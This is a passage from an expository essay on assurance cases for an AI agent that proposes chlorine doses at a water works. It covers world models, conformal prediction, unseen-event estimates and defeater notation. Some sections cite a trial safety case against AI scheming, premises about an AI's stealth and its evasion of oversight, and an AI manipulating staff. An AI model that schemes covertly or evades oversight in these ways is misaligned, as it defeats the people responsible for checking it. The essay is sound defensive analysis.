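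According to Worden (2026) in *AI and World Models*, better physics wouldn't settle the matter, because the unforeseen consequences of an AI system's actions affect people's social lives as much as the physical world. A model meant to veto harmful actions therefore has to predict what people will do and think. Worden wants models of the physical, social and mental worlds, all in conventional software that engineers can analyse. At the water works, chlorine at a level that is safe in drinking water can injure kidney patients if a dialysis clinic doesn't filter it out, and a purely physical model can't predict whether such a clinic will open in the town next year.

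Dickson's case is strongest against guarantees about final outcomes, such as "no resident comes to harm", and much weaker against guarantees such as "the chlorine at the outlet stays within its range for the next hour". Dickson accepts that engineers may get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, and a short list of measurable quantities may be enough for such guarantees. The owner then has to argue separately that keeping those quantities in range keeps the residents safe.

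### World models written by language models

In 2024, Dickson saw little evidence that AI would soon help much with modelling, as opposed to proving. Language models now also write formal world models, and researchers have begun to check those world models.

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, formalised nine simple games by hand, then gave five language models plain descriptions of the games. Each language model had to turn each description into a formal model that specifies the players, states, actions and probabilities. Each made three attempts per game, producing 135 formal models.

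A mechanical audit checked whether each of the 135 models ran and was consistent, for instance whether its probabilities added up to 1, and 134 passed. Djaffal and colleagues then compared these with the handwritten references over the first three moves, ignoring differences in the names of players, states and actions, and found that only 28 matched exactly.

They also scored partial agreement. If a model reproduces a share $c$ of the reference's structure, and the reference supports a share $p$ of the model's structure, the score is

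$$\frac{2cp}{c+p},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.366. In the games, the language models mostly added things. Claude Opus 5 invented bids that one game's description excluded, and ended up with 101 states. In open-ended situations with no single correct model, four of the five mostly left things out, and reproduced only 21 to 38 per cent of the structure that Djaffal and colleagues expected.

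The other 106 game models weren't necessarily wrong, because a situation can have several reasonable formalisations and the score penalises a model that divides the same states more finely. The benchmark is also small, and Djaffal and colleagues didn't measure whether the differences would change a plan or a safety conclusion. But the audit compares a model only with itself, so passing it is hardly evidence for N, and the river has no handwritten reference to compare its model with.

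A flawless proof about a model can also mislead if the model is missing a rule. In *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an AI system explores unfamiliar games, writes down their rules and proves theorems about them. Its models reproduced winning play on all 183 levels of 25 public games, which is more than Dickson's scepticism would suggest. Pan and colleagues then gave the system two levels with too few moves to win and asked whether a win was possible. In all six runs, the proof checker Lean accepted a proof that winning was impossible.

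Each proof also implied a minimum cost for winning, which was correct in four runs. In the other two, the system proved minimums of 20 and 47, but the actual minimums were 19 and 36. One model omitted a way of collecting fuel, and the other gave range as the reason a shot failed when the cause was terrain. When the researchers told the system only that a lower-cost win existed, it found both mistakes. They could give this hint because they had searched the whole game, but such a complete search is impossible for a river.

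Comparing a model with the real system at random moments may not reveal the gap either. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a game with a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. At that rate, the chance that random games all miss the rule is about 60 per cent for 20 games and 8 per cent for 100. A model without the rule passed a check on random games with a perfect score, but a planner using it won 40 per cent of its games, compared with 50 per cent for a planner with the full rules. Supplying more examples didn't help, because the language models that wrote the game models as code never inferred the missing rule from them.

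In another of Aguilar Martín's games, a faulty model passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. Engineers at the water works should therefore compare the plant model with the real plant under the unusual doses the agent tends to propose, as well as on ordinary days.

### Exchangeability

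N excludes surprises altogether. Statisticians often make a weaker assumption, called exchangeability, which allows surprises to keep arriving at the same rate as before. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) explains in *Conformal Blindness* that a sequence of cases is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable, so past and future cases could swap places without changing the odds. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. If a new version of the agent arrives at the water works in June and starts proposing different doses, the cases there are no longer exchangeable.

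Conformal prediction, a popular way of adding error margins to a model's predictions, depends on this assumption. Suppose a program predicts the chlorine level one hour after each dose.

1. Record the size of the program's error for 99 past doses that played no part in building it.
2. Put the errors in order and take the 90th smallest, say 0.05 milligrams per litre.
3. Report the next prediction with a margin of 0.05 either way.

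The next error brings the total to 100. If the errors are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so (ignoring ties) it is among the 90 smallest with probability

$$\frac{90}{99+1}=90\%.$$

The program doesn't have to predict well, because bad predictions just make the margin wider. But if a flood has changed the river, the new error may well be larger than all the others, and the calculation no longer applies.

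The guarantee is also an average, so it can hold even if the margin is wrong on every wet day, as long as wet days are rare enough. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that such a guarantee held on images like those used to set it, but failed when the researchers changed only the mix of classes.

The size of the failure is hard to foresee. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic to test eight supply-chain prediction tasks, with margins meant to contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time. On data from the months Lee used to set the margins, they contained it between 84 and almost 100 per cent of the time, depending on the task. On later data, the range was 12 to 100 per cent. Standard statistical tests detected a change in all eight tasks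 but did not identify which would fail badly. The worst failures tended to occur in models that relied heavily on a single input, though this pattern was much weaker for some other types of model.

No record can confirm that future cases will be exchangeable with past ones, because the future cases aren't in it. Even after those cases occur, a standard test can miss a drastic change. In Hallberg Szabadváry's example of this, the predictions stayed valid, but that doesn't make such a change harmless, since the chlorine predictions could also stay valid while a solvent made the water dangerous.

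### The chance that the next case is of an unseen kind

If exchangeability does hold, the record can show roughly how often to expect something new. The method is another product of Good and Turing's wartime codebreaking, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). Let $n$ be the number of cases so far and $f_1$ the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is

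$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose the engineers sort last year's 2,000 episodes, one for each proposal, into kinds by the state of the plant, such as "algae in the reservoir while the river is low". They find 40 kinds that occurred only once, so the estimate is $40/2000$, or 2 per cent.

This works because exchangeability lets the engineers treat the next episode like one picked at random from the 2,000 and imagined as the last. The randomly picked episode would have been new exactly when its kind appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of 40 of the 2,000.

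N's allowance is 1 uncovered state in 2 million proposals, and 2 per cent is 40,000 times as much. However, the plant model may already cover a kind of episode that nobody has seen. If the engineers wrote the model before looking at the record, they can limit the count to one-off kinds that the model left out. If there was just one, the estimated chance that the next episode is both new and outside the model is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent, which is still 1,000 times the allowance.

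*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents. Developers want to know how likely an agent is to fail in a way they haven't seen, and to stop testing once that probability is low enough. If they recalculate the estimate after every test and stop at the first good result, they will tend to stop too early. Li and colleagues therefore construct an upper limit on that probability that has a 95 per cent chance of holding throughout testing.

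They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. It needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 per cent, and the water works needs a limit 200,000 times lower.

Such estimates depend on cases being independent draws from a source that doesn't change, or that changes in a way the testers know exactly and can correct for. At the water works, proposals arrive five or six times a day, so a strange condition that lasts one day appears in the record about five times. It then doesn't count as a kind seen once, which makes the estimate too low. The engineers should count each spell of unusual conditions as one case, however many proposals arrive during it.

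The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide episodes into kinds. It is 0 if they sort episodes only by season, but 100 per cent if they include the exact time and temperature, because every episode is then unique. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, sorted recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities, then into 78 kinds by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The finer division sharply raised the estimated share of situations with too few examples. With an even finer one, about 95 per cent of the probability belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples.

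The engineers can sort episodes only by what they record. An episode with solvent in the water looks like any other if no instrument detects solvent. The Good–Turing estimate can reveal unfamiliar combinations of the listed variables, but not a variable missing from the list.

The owner also can't learn from the estimate how bad an unseen case would be. Some of the 2 per cent may be harmless, such as a festival that doubles demand for a day. But it could also include an event that has a 1 in a million chance of occurring with each proposal and would make 10,000 people ill. A year's record would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of containing that event, yet it would cause an average of 20 illnesses a year. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can bound the expected harm if arbitrarily rare events can do unlimited damage. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each kind of case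 by its consequences, but somebody would have to choose weights for kinds that nobody has seen.

### Weaker forms of N and what they cost

Since N can't be confirmed as it stands, engineers can try to make the proof depend on something weaker.

One way to avoid missing something important is over-approximation, in which the model allows more behaviour than the real system has. As Pan and colleagues note, a proof that something is impossible carries over to the real system if the model includes every change of state that can really happen. The model can even leave some out, as long as it includes the easiest routes to the outcome that the proof rules out.

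For example, suppose chlorine must stay between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre all the way from the plant to the furthest tap, and water loses some chlorine on the way. Instead of assuming a loss of exactly 20 per cent, the engineers can prove the dose safe for every loss up to some maximum:

| Greatest loss the proof allows for | Levels the gate may permit at the plant (mg per litre) |
|---|---|
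| 20% | 0.63 to 2 |
| 40% | 0.83 to 2 |
| 75% | exactly 2 |
| 80% | none |

With a maximum of 40 per cent, the proof covers an unknown substance that uses up some of the chlorine, which is an advantage over a longer list of named causes. But raising the maximum makes the gate refuse more doses that would have been safe, and at 80 per cent the plant can't operate. The proof still doesn't cover a substance that turns chlorine into something poisonous, because the model has no variable for the poison.

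Engineers can also use several models instead of one. Worden describes a proposal by Yoshua Bengio for a world model that keeps many hypotheses and gives each a probability. If a dose is safe under most hypotheses but harmful under one that has a 1 per cent probability, the gate can treat the dose as having at least a 1 per cent chance of harm and refuse it. The engineers then need only assume that at least one of their models is adequate.

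This takes more computing time and makes the gate more cautious, since one pessimistic model can block a dose. It also works poorly if the models have the same gaps. When five language models describe the plant differently, their disagreements show engineers what to investigate, but if all five omit the solvent, comparing them won't reveal the omission. If the probabilities assigned to the listed models add up to 1, none is left for the possibility that every listed model is wrong. The engineers can reserve a small probability for that, but they have little evidence for how large it should be.

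Another option is to restrict where the system may operate. Worden gives the example of a steam locomotive, which is complicated but runs on rails, so its safety case needn't cover fields and beaches. The gate could accept proposals only while flow, temperature, acidity and other readings stay within set limits. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, stresses that a system must keep checking such limits while it operates and work out how any departure from them affects safety.

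Suppose the limits would have excluded 35 of last year's 40 one-off kinds, along with 400 ordinary episodes. Of the remaining 1,565 episodes, 5 are of kinds seen only once, so the estimated chance of an unseen kind within the limits falls from 2 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. But the agent can't be used for 22 per cent of proposals. The engineers should also check the 0.3 per cent estimate on another year's record, because they may have fitted the limits to last year's oddities.

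Outside the limits, the plant needs a safe fallback, a simple action that doesn't rely on the model. Finding one can be difficult because it has to work in the conditions the engineers understand least. Keeping the last approved dose is no use if a flood has just changed the water. Closing the outlet and supplying the town from a storage tank is safer, but the owner has to build the tank, and it will eventually run dry. The fallback also won't start if the only problem is a solvent that no meter detects.

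The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 addresses this problem. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a car brakes hard because its radar mistakes a metal drain cover for an obstacle. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers improve the design or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable. They search for unknown ones using methods such as long drives on real roads and randomised simulations, then treat each one they find as known.

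The standard requires a manufacturer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and to monitor the cars after they go on sale. It doesn't require the manufacturer to show that no unknown hazardous scenario remains. Even so, gathering the evidence can take years. If the target is at most one harmful event in 100 million kilometres, the rule of three requires 300 million kilometres without one. A hundred cars that each cover 500 kilometres a day would need more than 16 years to drive that far, and a major software update could make much of the evidence out of date.

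The owner of the waterworks can search in a similar way. A laboratory could test monthly samples for hundreds of substances that the plant's meters don't measure. Engineers could study accidents at other waterworks and ask factories upstream what they store. If they learn that a factory keeps solvent beside the river, they can add the solvent to the model and install a detector for it. They still won't know about a chemical that nobody mentioned and the laboratory didn't test for.

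## Recording an untestable premise so that a reviewer can see it

Nobody can confirm some parts of H, A and N, even after the laboratory has tested its samples and the hired attackers have finished their work. The owner has to enter these parts in the assurance case. A reviewer with a day to read several hundred pages should be able to find each one, see what depends on it and learn why nobody could test it. Engineers usually draw the case's argument as a diagram, and the symbol they choose for an unconfirmed premise affects whether the case looks finished.

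### Notations for an unconfirmed premise

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a popular way to draw safety arguments. Claims appear in boxes called goals, with arrows down to the subclaims and evidence that support them. An assumption appears as an oval marked "A". A formal description of the notation from fortiss, a German research institute, defines an assumption as a statement that the author intentionally leaves unsubstantiated. A typical example is "all hazards have been identified", placed beside a step that deals with each hazard in turn. The owner could draw H the same way.

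This takes little effort. According to the Safety Critical Systems Club's *GSN and SACM*, an assumption becomes a claim declared "assumed" when engineers convert the diagram to SACM, a machine-readable format, so a program could list every assumption for the reviewer. But Adelard, which makes software for assurance cases, explains that an assumption can mark either uncertainty or a claim that another party deals with. A reviewer who sees H in an oval can't tell which is meant.

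Claims-arguments-evidence diagrams, on which Assurance 2.0 builds, can use a side-claim instead. This is a claim $W$ whose purpose is to ensure that the subclaims $S_1,\dots,S_n$ really do imply the claim $C$ above them:

$$W \Rightarrow \big((S_1 \wedge \dots \wedge S_n) \Rightarrow C\big).$$

This is logically equivalent to $(W \wedge S_1 \wedge \dots \wedge S_n) \Rightarrow C$, so the argument depends on $W$ as much as on any other subclaim. If H is a side-claim without evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby treat that branch as unfinished, which makes the gap hard to overlook. But if the author marks the side-claim as an assumption, the branch counts as complete and the gap is easier to overlook.

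Assurance 2.0 offers two treatments for a doubt that remains. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a system designed to survive two faults that might one day meet a third. The author can assume that there will never be more than two and attach a probability of doubt, which then reduces confidence in the claims above. Or the author can attach an open defeater to the step, recording that the conclusion doesn't follow if a third fault is possible. For H, the options compare as follows:

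| Notation | How H appears | Effect on the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| GSN assumption | An oval beside the argument | None |
| Side-claim | A claim that needs its own evidence | Unfinished until H has support, or the author marks it as an assumption |
| Assumption with a probability | A claim with, say, 2 per cent doubt | Confidence falls slightly |
| Open defeater | An objection to the step that uses H | Unsupported until someone removes, mitigates or accepts the objection |

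Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the open defeater because it records the concern more explicitly. Suppose the owner gives H 2 per cent doubt, and A and N 1 per cent each. Confidence in the top claim is then about 96 per cent, but a reader who sees only that figure can't tell whether the doubt comes from one weak premise or from many slightly doubtful ones. An open defeater makes the claim it challenges "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, however good the other evidence is. Someone then has to decide what to do about H before the case can be complete.

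The source of the 2 per cent would also be unclear. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used one language model to simulate 50 experts, who estimated the probability of eight defeaters in a case about cyberattacks. Seven of the estimates fell between 62 and 73 per cent, and they changed little over ten runs. The small variation between runs shows that the method is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the answers are right. The simulated experts had been well calibrated on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, but an untestable premise may never produce an outcome to compare with the forecast.

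Bloomfield and Rushby recommend probabilities mainly for less critical systems, where an owner may accept less confidence in return for less work. The open defeater also has a weakness, because once someone accepts it as a residual doubt, it no longer affects the logical assessment of the case. If they can accept it just by ticking a box, H becomes an ordinary assumption again, so the record has to include the reasons for accepting it.

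An owner who already uses GSN can also record open defeaters. According to the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), the notation now has a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for anything a challenge has defeated.

### Contextual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by the part of the argument they affect. A deductiveness doubt is that the subclaims may be incomplete and so only suggest the conclusion. An evidential doubt concerns the evidence, and an interior doubt is that a logically valid step may not apply to the system being assessed.

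Barrett and colleagues suggest a fourth category for frontier AI, contextual doubt, though they call their analysis preliminary. It covers external factors that significantly affect safety but are outside the developer's control. They relate it to the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work safely. At the water works, A and N mostly raise contextual doubts, because the owner doesn't control what thieves learn or what factories store upstream. H raises them only partly, because the owner chooses and trains the operators.

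The new category overlaps with the old ones. A third fault may also come from the environment, but Bloomfield and Rushby class it as a deductiveness doubt. The label is still useful because it shows what kind of work could help. Thinking harder about the argument is often enough to repair a faulty step, but engineers can learn about a new factory only by watching the river and its surroundings.

Contextual doubts are also hard to assess. Assurance 2.0 asks for the likelihood and consequences of each residual doubt. The cyberattack case relies on monitoring to detect every novel attack within a day, because nobody can test an AI model for attacks that nobody has imagined. If the monitoring might be too slow, someone has to estimate how likely such an attack is to go undetected for longer and how much harm it would do, which requires knowledge of the same unimagined attacks. Barrett and colleagues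 suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing each hazard. Leaving the likelihood blank in the record and explaining why seems better than entering an invented number.

### Conditions of use

Some premises come to the owner from a supplier. A company that makes a safety component can't know every system that customers will put it in, so it states the conditions under which its safety claim holds. Under IEC 61508, it records these conditions in a safety manual. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the term "assumptions of use" for a component developed without a particular vehicle in mind, and the railway standard EN 50129 uses "safety application conditions".

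In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say AI developers should do the same, and report that they currently don't. The paper considers whether a customer could reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5. The case relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Its threshold for severe harm, which a review had put at more than $1 billion, was also far too high for many customers.

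For example, the supplier of the water works' agent might write, "This claim holds if a trained operator reads every proposal and handles no more than ten an hour." This turns the supplier's assumption into an obligation for the owner, who can check it against the staff rota. The condition "if the operator never approves a harmful proposal" would also make the owner responsible for H, but H would be no easier to test.

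### The robotics-company trial

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues drew these conclusions from a trial they reported in August 2026. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent to write its product code. The team tried to build a case that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They focused on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's intentions.

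A table listed 18 defeaters, with the part of the case each one affected, its status and its severity. One had been superseded and the other 17 were unresolved. Some needed only more work. For example, the case used the term "basic situational awareness" so loosely that an evaluator could design tests to reach a desired result. A better definition would fix this. The 1 in 10,000 target also had no derivation.

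Entry 17 records a doubt about the claim that the team had identified all residual risks, because continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. The team rated this doubt high and noted that neither more evidence nor better arguments could resolve it. A company can measure a particular change, such as reviewers spending less time on each piece of code, but only after somebody has thought of it, and there may be other changes that nobody has foreseen. The same doubt applies to H.

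The table has a column for severity but none for what could settle a defeater, so the most important fact about entry 17, that testing cannot settle it, appears as a remark beside its rating. A separate column would make such entries easier to find. The team never had to decide whether to accept entry 17, because the case was too immature for them to assess its residual doubts. They changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more controls and evidence. The trial shows that engineers can record this kind of premise, but it does not show how real managers would respond to it, because it used an invented company and hardly any real evidence.

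The team found further gaps in their case by comparing it with guidance from another field, British government advice on employees who betray their organisations. They realised they had ignored the possibility that an AI could influence staff for harmful ends.

### Felicitous falsehoods

The team also looked for "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. These are idealisations that aren't literally true but are true enough for the decision, and they help people understand the system by leaving things out. Everyone knows from the start that a felicitous falsehood isn't true, whereas an ordinary assumption may turn out to be.

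The team examined four candidates from Google DeepMind's case:

- An AI's ability to act unnoticed is like a human's.
- Oversight works as well on an AI as on human staff.
- Situational awareness consists of exactly three abilities.
- An AI without stealth and situational awareness can't cause unacceptable harm by scheming.

None of the four premises qualified as a simplification. The team had already replaced the one about oversight, and it recorded the other three as defeaters because they lacked enough evidence. This result is useful because calling a premise "a simplification" can make it sound harmless when nobody has checked whether it is true enough.

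Whether a simplification is accurate enough also depends on what it is used for. Earlier calculations assumed that an operator's misses are independent. Suppose instead that one year in ten is bad, perhaps because of staff shortages, and that operators miss 1 in 10 harmful proposals in a bad year and none in other years. The average miss rate is then 1 in 100.

With one operator and 20 harmful proposals a year, assuming that misses are independent at that average rate gives an 18 per cent chance of a harmful dose in a year. The actual chance is about 9 per cent because the misses cluster in a few years, so the assumption overstates the risk. With two operators who have their bad years together, the assumption understates the risk, because it gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both will miss the same proposal when the actual chance is 1 in 1,000. The owner should therefore record where the case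 assumes independence and whether doing so overstates or understates the risk.

### A Defeater Card for H

In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed that engineers document defeaters as systematically as they document hazards in a hazard log. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) offer a form for doing so in *Defeater Cards*. They had found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for a good record, such as who found the defeater, where it applies and what risk remains after mitigation. Their card records what the defeater is, why it matters, who examined it, when it arises, where it applies and how people will deal with it.

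Their card for a drone is far more specific. The drone's safety argument relies on its sensors backing one another up, but badly calibrated sensors can make related errors, and combining their readings amplifies those errors. The card lists glare near the horizon as a trigger. It also notes that the proposed remedy isn't available on every drone and that the drone could still miss another aircraft.

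Suppose the operators at the water works have passed 300 hidden tests without a miss. A shortened card for H could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defeater | An operator may approve a harmful proposal |
| Status | Open |
| Source | The gate's safety proof, which takes H as given |
| Rationale | The argument needs a miss rate of about 1 in 20,000. The tests support 1 in 100, and only for the kinds of proposal tested. Supporting the required rate would take about 60,000 tests without a miss |
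| Underlying assumption | Operators can't tell hidden tests from ordinary work |
| Scope | All harmful proposals; the test results cover only the present staff, shifts, screen and agent version |
| Severity | Significant: one wrong approval can cause a harmful dose |
| What could set it off | Fatigue, several alarms at once, a persuasive explanation, a long run of sound proposals |
| Trigger for review | A missed test; a new agent version, screen or shift pattern; more than 20 harmful proposals in a year |
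| Residual risk | Up to an 18 per cent chance of a harmful dose each year from the kinds tested, against a target of 0.1 per cent; unknown for other kinds |

The card separates two meanings of "trigger": an event that might cause an operator to make a mistake, such as an alarm in the control room, and a reason to reopen the card, such as a new version of the agent. Gohar and colleagues put the first under "when" and the second under "how".

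The last row rules out simply accepting H. In Assurance 2.0, a doubt whose risk exceeds the owner's threshold can't be treated as residual, so somebody has to eliminate or mitigate it. The risk here may be 180 times the target, without counting untested kinds of proposal.

Gohar and colleagues haven't yet studied how other people use the cards, and completing a card takes time. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people omit, misclassify or selectively include defeaters to make a case look robust. A reviewer who receives forty cards about minor faults and none about the operator should ask why the operator isn't covered.

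### How a recorded premise can still escape notice

An author can hide a premise in a definition without meaning to. GSN has "context" elements for background information, and *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) shows how readers can interpret them differently. A context element that reads "Control System Definition" might identify the system under discussion, refer the reader to a document, or mean that the system in operation matches the definition. Only the last reading is a claim that could be false, and a reader who chooses another won't check it.

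Graydon also reproduces an example from the GSN standard in which the goal is a failure rate below one in a million a year. An author has attached "System has no common mode failures" as context. This is a substantial claim about the system, that no single cause makes several parts fail together, and the standard advises the author to show it as an assumption.

The owner can find such premises by asking whether any event at the plant would make a definition false. "An approval is a signature made with the operator's key" only fixes the meaning of a word. "An approval is the operator's signature on a proposal that the operator has read and judged safe" contains two premises about the operator, and the gate checks only the signature. A reviewer can miss N in the same way if the case defines "harmful" by the plant model and doesn't mention N, because the proof then seems to cover every real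 harm.

Another danger is to hand a premise to a case that nobody writes. Referring to other cases is normal practice, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests that authors can use an assumption to document how one system interacts with another. In the RobotCorp trial, the team divided the permitted 1 in 10,000 among several causes of harm:

| Cause of harm | Permitted probability | Where the argument is |
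|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate case, outside the project |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | A separate case, outside the project |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | The team's own case |

Three quarters of the permitted probability therefore depended on cases that the team didn't write. They said so, and it was reasonable for a 12-week exercise. But in a real project, the diagram could look complete while nobody was working on the other two cases.

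Even if both cases exist, their assumptions may not match. The water works' case might leave key theft to the IT department's security case, while the security case assumes that control-room staff never lend anyone their cards. Barrett, Fox and colleagues include a check for such mismatches in their list of questions for authors. The owner can also keep a defeater open until the other case exists, and record that case's title, version and the person responsible for it.

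A list of premises can also be so long that nobody weighs any of them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 minor doubts of one kind might be acceptable but 100 would not, because small risks add up. If a case rests on 100 independent premises, each 99 per cent certain, the chance that all of them are true is only 37 per cent. In the cyberattack case, Barrett and colleagues found that even a fragment with seven parts needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part to reach 95 per cent overall.

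The owner can sort the entries by their effect on the decision. Deleting entries would shorten the list without making the case safer. In the RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues proposed that decision-makers list what they don't understand and note, for each item, whether their decision depends on understanding it. The owner can ask the same question about each premise. At the water works, H, N and the premises about forged signatures and stolen keys belong on the first page, because the safety argument fails if any of them is false. Twenty doubts about the spelling of chemical names in the operator's manual can share one entry further down, as long as somebody has checked that no two names are easy to confuse.

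## Removing doubts one at a time by eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation is a method for turning broad doubts into narrow ones. H is on the first page of the water works' assurance case, but the doubt "an operator may approve a harmful proposal" is too broad to act on. An engineer could settle a narrower one, such as "the screen cuts off the last digit of the dose", in ten minutes. Users of the method list the reasons why a claim may be false, split each into more specific reasons, and remove as many as they can with evidence. Someone then has to accept or refuse the doubt that remains, which is called residual doubt.

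### From Bacon to assurance cases

In 1620, Francis Bacon proposed establishing scientific theories by refuting the reasons they might be false. The twentieth-century philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used this idea to grade hypotheses by how many reasons for doubt they had survived. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) applied the idea to assurance cases.

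Eliminative argumentation treats safety arguments as defeasible, which means that new information can overturn the conclusion of a reasonable argument. Such an argument has the form "if E, then usually C, unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are exceptions. The list is left open because nobody ever knows all the exceptions.

Each exception is a defeater, and it can attack the claim, the evidence or the inference between them. The table shows this for two arguments. One is a standard example from logic, "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird". The other is that an operator misses at most 1 harmful proposal in 100 because 300 hidden tests produced no misses.

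| Defeater | What it asserts | Tweety | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim is false | Tweety is a penguin | An audit shows that the operator approved 3 of last year's 20 harmful proposals |
| Undermining | The evidence is bad | Tweety is a bat | The log recorded some misses as passes |
| Undercutting | The inference fails | Tweety is too young to fly | The tests contained only crude overdoses |

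If the tests contained only crude overdoses, the operator may still be reliable, but the argument no longer gives a good reason to think so, and the owner needs better tests. If the audit is right, better tests won't help, and the owner has to change the system or the claim.

### Confidence as a count

Eliminative argumentation expresses confidence in a claim as the number of doubts removed out of the total identified. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein discuss whether the markings on a medical device's keypad are ambiguous. An expert review found no ambiguity, and the logs showed no user errors. The three list six doubts about this evidence and consider four removed, so confidence is "4 out of 6". The two remaining doubts, which matter more than the score, are that the people who tried the keypad, or the conditions in which they used it, were unusual.

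This score isn't a probability of two thirds, as an example from Goodenough and colleagues shows. A program has four blocks of code, any of which might contain an error so gross that every run through it would fail. One test runs three of the blocks successfully. If each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an error, the test raises the probability that the program has none only from 0.996 to 0.999. The count of eliminated doubts rises from 0 out of 4 to 3 out of 4, which better reflects what the test achieved.

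The count also depends on how the author divides the argument. The same program has only two paths from start to finish, and the test followed one of them. An author who lists one doubt for each path would report 1 out of 2 on the same evidence, so scores from differently structured arguments aren't comparable.

The count also doesn't rise with extra evidence once a doubt is gone. If 300 clean trials remove the doubt that the operator may miss more than 1 in 100, another 300 leave the count unchanged, although they halve the upper bound on the miss rate. The water works' owner has a numerical target, so the count can't replace the earlier calculations. Goodenough and colleagues suggest putting the required probability into the claim and then listing the reasons to doubt that claim.

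### A proof as evidence

A proof can also be evidence in an eliminative argument. Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, consider the claim that a real system has property P, supported by a proof that a model of the system has property Q. They give three general reasons to doubt this step:

- The proof has a bug.
- The model isn't credible, because its structure, its parameters or the environment it assumes don't match the real system.
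- The theorem doesn't state the property, because Q and P aren't equivalent.

At the water works, Q is the gate's invariant and P is that no harmful dose reaches the town. H, A and N connect Q to P.

Another of their examples, about stopping unauthorised users from starting an engine, shows three things that could make a model credible. A tool derived the model from the actual code, engineers had been unable to prove the property in earlier versions of the model, and they checked that the model could reach all its states. The model of the gate needs this last check too, because a model in which the gate never executes anything would trivially satisfy the invariant.

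Goodenough and Weinstock also work through a case in which the proof is beyond dispute. By Pythagoras' theorem, a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 has a hypotenuse of exactly 5. The claim, however, is about a physical triangle, and it requires 99 per cent confidence that the third side is within 0.02 of 5. Measurement gives the short sides as 3 ± 0.02 and 4 ± 0.02 and the angle between them as 90 ± 1 degrees, each with 99 per cent confidence. For any angle $\theta$, the third side is

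$$C=\sqrt{A^2+B^2-2AB\cos\theta}.$$

Near these values, an error in $A$ changes $C$ by 0.6 times as much, and an error in $B$ by 0.8 times as much. An error in the angle changes $C$ by 2.4 times its size in radians, and 1 degree is about 0.0175 radians. The three measurements therefore contribute errors of 0.012, 0.016 and 0.042. If they are independent and normally distributed, they combine to

$$\sqrt{0.012^2+0.016^2+0.042^2}\approx 0.046.$$

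Goodenough and Weinstock report 5 ± 0.05 at 99 per cent confidence, but only 66 per cent confidence for the required ± 0.02. (The approximation here gives about 73 per cent.) So even with a perfect proof, the claim does not meet the requirement. According to the formula, measuring the angle to a tenth of a degree would reduce the margin to about 0.02, while better measurements of the sides would hardly help.

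The owner has only part of such a formula for H. The expression $1-(1-q)^{20}$ relates the yearly risk to the operator's miss rate, $q$. But there is no law for calculating $q$ from the things that determine it, such as tiredness, the number of alarms and how persuasive the agent's explanation is. Nobody can measure persuasiveness to within 1 per cent, and a single added sentence might turn a rejection into an approval.

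N has a different problem, which the triangle example shares. One doubt Goodenough and Weinstock list is that the triangle might not lie in a plane, as when it is drawn on a globe. The error calculation doesn't cover this doubt because its formula has no term for curvature, just as the plant model has no term for an unlisted solvent.

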